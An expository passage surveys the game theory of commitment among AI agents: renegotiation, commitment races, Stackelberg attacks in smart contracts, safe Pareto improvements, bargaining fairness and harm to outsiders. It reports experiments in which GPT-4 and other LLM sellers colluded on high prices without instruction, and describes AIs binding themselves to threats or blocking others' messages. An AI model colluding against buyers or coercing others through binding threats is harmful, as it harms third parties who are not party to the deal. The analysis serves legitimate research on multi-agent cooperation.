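Even when both sides know the facts, the prospect of renegotiation can weaken a contract's penalties, as it weakens grim trigger. Suppose the contract for the base game imposes a fine of 1.5 for defecting, payable to an outsider. After one agent defects, both can gain by cancelling the fine and sharing the 1.5 they save. If they split it equally, the defector pays its partner 0.75 and keeps 2.25, which is more than the 2 it would have earned by cooperating. With this split, the fine would have to exceed 2 to deter defection. A side payment of 1.5 to the injured agent avoids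 this problem, because that agent would lose money by cancelling it and so would refuse.

Kultti (2005) argues more generally, in the lecture notes *FDPE IO-THEORY PART 2*, that the ability to renegotiate adds no useful outcomes and removes some useful threats. Parties can foresee the result of renegotiation, so even if they ruled renegotiation out, they could write that result into the original contract whenever they wanted it. This argument assumes that the parties can anticipate what will happen and write it down, which parties to an incomplete contract often cannot do.

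A well-known objection to incomplete-contract theory concerns the same issue. As Huang and colleagues explain, the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that parties do not need to describe future states if, among other conditions, they can predict the possible payoffs and commit never to renegotiate. A contract defined in terms of payoffs could then achieve the same result as one that describes the states. According to an article on the economics site VoxEU, this argument led Hart to change his research agenda radically. Critics doubted that people could commit never to renegotiate or cope with such complicated contracts.

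AI agents might find the commitment easier to make because they could use a smart contract that they cannot change later. But they may still be able to sign a second contract that reverses the first one's payments.

In the fishing experiment, agents renegotiated too little. They could vote on a new contract every month, but they renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which an enforced contract was provably inefficient. In one set of five runs with prosocial GPT-4o agents and unpredictable growth, the lake survived every time, but in three runs each agent caught only about one ton a month.

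## Threats, unequal gains and harm to outsiders

Even a complete contract that works as intended can do harm, because an agent can bind itself to a threat as easily as to a promise.

### Committing to a demand

Suppose A and B can share 10 units if they agree how to divide them, and otherwise get nothing. Assume they split the 10 equally if neither can commit in advance. Now A deploys a program that rejects any deal giving A less than 9, and A cannot change it or switch it off. B can choose only between 1 and nothing, so it accepts 1. If A had merely announced the demand, B could have refused, knowing that A would rather take 5 than nothing.

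This threat costs no welfare, because the total is still 10. Welfare can fall when both agents are able to commit and neither sees the other's decision in time:

| | B commits to 9 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to 9** | 0, 0 | 9, 1 |
| **A stays flexible** | 1, 9 | 5, 5 |

If both commit, their demands add up to 18 and neither gets anything. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent commits and the other gives way. In the third, each commits with probability 0.8, so both commit 64% of the time and each agent's expected payoff is 1.8. The average total is then 3.6, compared with 10 if neither could commit.

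Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, found the same pattern in a model where committing has a small cost. If commitments never fail, only three outcomes survive the repeated removal of strictly dominated strategies. In two of them one side takes the whole gain, and in the third conflict is likely. The problem is that agents bind themselves separately. According to *Bilateral Commitment*, two players who can each commit but cannot sign a binding agreement together reach only inefficient outcomes, except in special cases.

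If each agent could see the other's commitment in time, they would avoid a clash, but each would also have a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that agents that choose purely by expected consequences may commit too soon, with disastrous results. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, and by then both have committed.

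In larger groups, the voting rule can affect whether bargaining is efficient. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players declare the smallest share they will accept, and each declaration binds only with some probability. An inefficient equilibrium always exists if everyone must consent to a deal, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough. This is probably because the majority can leave out a player who demands too much.

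### Threats in smart contracts

Smart contracts make such commitments practical because their owners cannot alter them and everyone can read them. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model a contract as a way for an agent to delete some of its own later moves. Suppose B chooses whether to give A a coin, and A can then set off a disaster that ruins them both. Without a contract, B keeps the coin because A would never carry out a threat to set off the disaster. If A first deploys a contract that sets off the disaster unless B gives A the coin, B hands it over. Subgame perfection no longer rules out the threat, because A has given up the option of doing nothing if B keeps the coin.

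B could protect itself if it moved first and committed never to hand over the coin. But if A goes first, its contract can also set off the disaster if B deploys a contract that rules out paying. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that going first is never a disadvantage, since an agent can always deploy an empty contract.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, call such moves Stackelberg attacks. A game is Stackelberg resilient if letting the players make these commitments, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They tested two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers.

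In one, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item, and both sides leave a deposit. A buyer that disputes a delivery matching the fingerprint loses its deposit. Suppose the buyer values the item at 10, the price is 5 and the deposit is 3. An honest trade gives the buyer 10 − 5 = 5. But the seller can commit to sending a wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the delivery even if the item is right. The buyer gets 10 − 5 − 3 = 2 if it complies and 0 if it refuses, so it complies. Their combined payoff is 3 lower than in an honest trade, because neither side gets the buyer's deposit back.

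The seller earns no more than in an honest trade, so this attack assumes a seller that harms others when it loses nothing by doing so. The buyer is vulnerable only because it can bind itself. Without that power, it would accept the right item once it arrived, and the seller could not force a false dispute.

The other escrow contract sends disputes to an outside judge that sometimes makes mistakes. A seller that provoked a false dispute might lose it, so the seller no longer has a reason to attack. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this contract is resilient. Checking for resilience is computationally intractable in general, but there is an efficient method for two-player games in which every move is visible.

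### Making conflict less costly

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose a way to limit the damage from incompatible demands without deciding who should give way. In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative. Each representative chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. Sending an army strictly dominates not sending one, because a country without an army loses 5 to a country with one. If both send armies and demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3.

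The countries could instead tell their representatives to send no armies, but to treat a double demand as if it were still worth −3 to each. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before and should make the same choices. For the countries, however, the worst outcome has become harmless:

| Representatives' choices | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
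| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. The new instructions then raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The Pareto improvement is "safe" because neither country is worse off in any row, so they can agree to the new instructions without knowing these probabilities.

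The argument depends on these assumptions:

- The instructions are public and binding, and each applies only if the other country gives the matching one. Otherwise, a country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.
- The representatives never choose strictly dominated actions, and removing those actions does not change how they play.
- They play two games with the same strategic structure in the same way, even if the real consequences differ.

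The last assumption could fail if LLM agents know that a double demand is harmless and so make demands more often. Owners may also change their behaviour. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent might choose a more aggressive strategy because it expects a safe Pareto improvement to soften any conflict, so its partner may refuse to take part. Agents could also make incompatible commitments before they consider such an arrangement.

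*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate when their original choices would lead to an inefficient outcome. Under certain conditions, each agent prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely to the other's demands. These conditions include committing simultaneously and being able to verify exactly how the other program would have responded to different programs. Versions with weaker requirements may be possible. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines promises that others can check afterwards by observing the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions.

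Payments can also help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider a game of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver −9 and every other outcome gives them a total of 6. The drivers choose "dare" or "swerve" hypothetically, then always carry out an outcome worth 6. Payments then leave each driver with what the hypothetical choices would have brought. After a hypothetical crash, the drivers must end with a total of −18, but they have actually received 6, so 24 is left over. They sell the right to this surplus to an outsider in advance and share the price. If each driver dares one time in six, a hypothetical crash happens once in 36 games, so the outsider would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67. At that price, the drivers' expected total rises from 5.33 to the maximum of 6.

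The scheme works only if the drivers can afford to pay out 24 and the outsider cannot influence their choices. In randomly generated games, allowing payments between the players made safe Pareto improvements more common and more valuable. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, since they can shift the gain from one player to the other.

### Bargaining power and fairness

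In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing a joint gain. If A would get d_A and B would get d_B without an agreement, the Nash bargaining solution is the feasible pair of payoffs a and b that maximises

(a − d_A) × (b − d_B).

Nash derived this formula from four conditions. The agents waste nothing, agents in identical positions get the same, the units of payoff make no difference, and removing options that the agents would not have chosen does not change the result. For the 10 units, the solution depends on what happens if talks fail:

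| If talks fail | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both get 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A gets 4 from another partner, B gets 0 | 7 | 3 |
| A pays 1 to inflict a loss of 4 on B | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Every row is efficient because the shares add up to 10, but that doesn't make every row fair. In the second row, the agreement gives each agent 3 more than it would get without one, which some people would call fair and others would not. The last row is harder to defend, because A improves its share by threatening B and never has to carry out the threat. Nash's formula treats both kinds of advantage alike.

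Agents that all want a fair deal may still disagree about what is fair. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, B can use at most 4, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution gives A 6 and B 4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard rule, gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets about 7.1 and B about 2.9. If A commits to rejecting anything below 7.1 and B commits to rejecting anything below 4, their demands total more than 10 and both get nothing.

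The right to make offers is another source of power. An agent that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer can keep almost all the gains from an agreement, as in the formal contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) expect agents deployed in the real world to compete for the right to make the offer, for example by blocking others' messages.

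Counteroffers reduce the advantage. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* summarises Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which the agents take turns proposing and what they lose by waiting determines their shares. If each rejection cuts all the available payoffs by a fifth, the first proposer gets 5.56 and the other 4.44. A deal elsewhere worth 4 would not improve either agent's share, because both get more by continuing to bargain. The 7–3 split in the table therefore fits cases where talks may collapse against the agents' wishes, leaving A with its 4.

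Agents can also agree before they know who will be stronger. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that such deals tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power. If A and B are equally likely to be the one that finds another partner, each would get either 7 or 3 by bargaining later, for an average of 5. Cautious agents would prefer to settle on 5 each now. The agreement would have to be binding, because whichever agent found another partner would want to reopen it.

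### When the parties gain and others lose

Welfare in most of these games includes only the players' payoffs. Suppose two sellers each have a unit cost of 2 and can charge 4 or 6. Eight buyers value the product at 8 and four others value it at 5. Buyers choose the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal.

| | Both charge 4 | Both charge 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sellers' joint profit** | 24 | 32 |
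| **Buyers' gain** | 36 | 16 |
| **Total** | 60 | 48 |

The sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 16 if both charge 6 and 12 if both charge 4, but if one undercuts the other, it earns 24 and the other earns nothing. When the sellers cooperate, their joint profit rises by 8 and the buyers lose 20, so the combined gains of buyers and sellers fall by 12. They fall because four buyers no longer buy a product that is worth more to them than it costs to make.

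Each method of securing cooperation also works for the sellers. Grim trigger sustains the high price if δ is at least (24 − 16)/(24 − 12) = 2/3. In a single round, charging the high price becomes the dominant strategy if a contract requires a seller who undercuts alone to pay the other more than 12. In both cases, normalised welfare measured for the sellers alone would rise from 0 to 1.

Experiments suggest that LLM agents can reach such outcomes without a contract. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that GPT-4 agents in a simulated market quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not message each other. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected prices. In 2025 Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that LLM sellers in simulated auctions colluded more when they could talk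 to one another.

Neither experiment offered the sellers contracts that a program would enforce. The closest evidence comes from the two sellers in CoopEval's Traveller's Dilemma, whose joint payoff rose with repeated play and rose further with enforced contracts. These gains would measure collusion if real customers had paid those prices. But the game had no customers and its actions had neutral labels, so it does not show whether the models would avoid colluding if they knew it would harm buyers.

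Theory also predicts that enforceable commitments can help bidders collude. Landis and Schwartzbach describe their earlier analysis of blockchain users who pay a miner to include their transactions in the next block. One user can commit first, get its transaction included for free and force the others into a lottery for the remaining space. This benefits all the users but leaves the miner worse off.

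Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so human cartels have to rely on secrecy and repeated dealings. A smart contract would collect the penalty for undercutting whether or not the agreement was legal. The transparency that let Duclaux and colleagues' programs cooperate would also help sellers collude, but on a public blockchain a competition authority could read the contract too.

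### Whether commitment reduces conflict on balance

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the case for stronger commitment. According to standard theories of international relations, wars are hard to avoid indefinitely mainly because states cannot reliably commit to peace, even when all of them would prefer it. States also spend heavily on preparing for conflict. AI systems that could make credible promises might avoid both war and this spending. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, the two countries avoided a war by making disclosure conditional on a fair offer.

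Leskelä also argues that promises may be easier to make credible than threats. Verifying a complex agent's intentions takes effort from both sides. A partner that expects to gain will make that effort, but the target of a threat can refuse to listen. She makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which are better suited to destructive threats than to complex trade agreements. Smart contracts may often fall under this exception because, as Landis and Schwartzbach note, a threatening contract only has to check whether the victim has deployed one exact text, without analysing what the victim's program does.

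The balance therefore depends partly on who can commit and in what order. If only A can bind itself in the division of 10, it takes 9 and none of the 10 is lost. If both agents can bind themselves and neither sees the other's choice, their commitments may clash and much of the gain may disappear. Having them commit in turn prevents this but gives power to whoever controls the order. Sun and colleagues explain that on blockchains, the party that orders the transactions can read other agents' commitments and profit by inserting its own just before or after them.

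A third party can sometimes stop a threat by acting early enough. Landis and Schwartzbach construct a game in which one agent's threat against another would also harm a third. The third agent can make the threat ineffective by committing to a response first, but the threat succeeds if the third agent can commit only after the others.

The buyers in the pricing example have no such opportunity. Since they lose 20 from the high price and the sellers gain only 8, they could in principle pay the sellers between 8 and 20 to keep the price at 4. But the twelve buyers would have to organise the payment, and paying once would give the sellers a reason to threaten another price rise. A rule that stops a contract platform from running price-fixing agreements would protect the buyers without such payments, unless the sellers could move to a platform without the rule.
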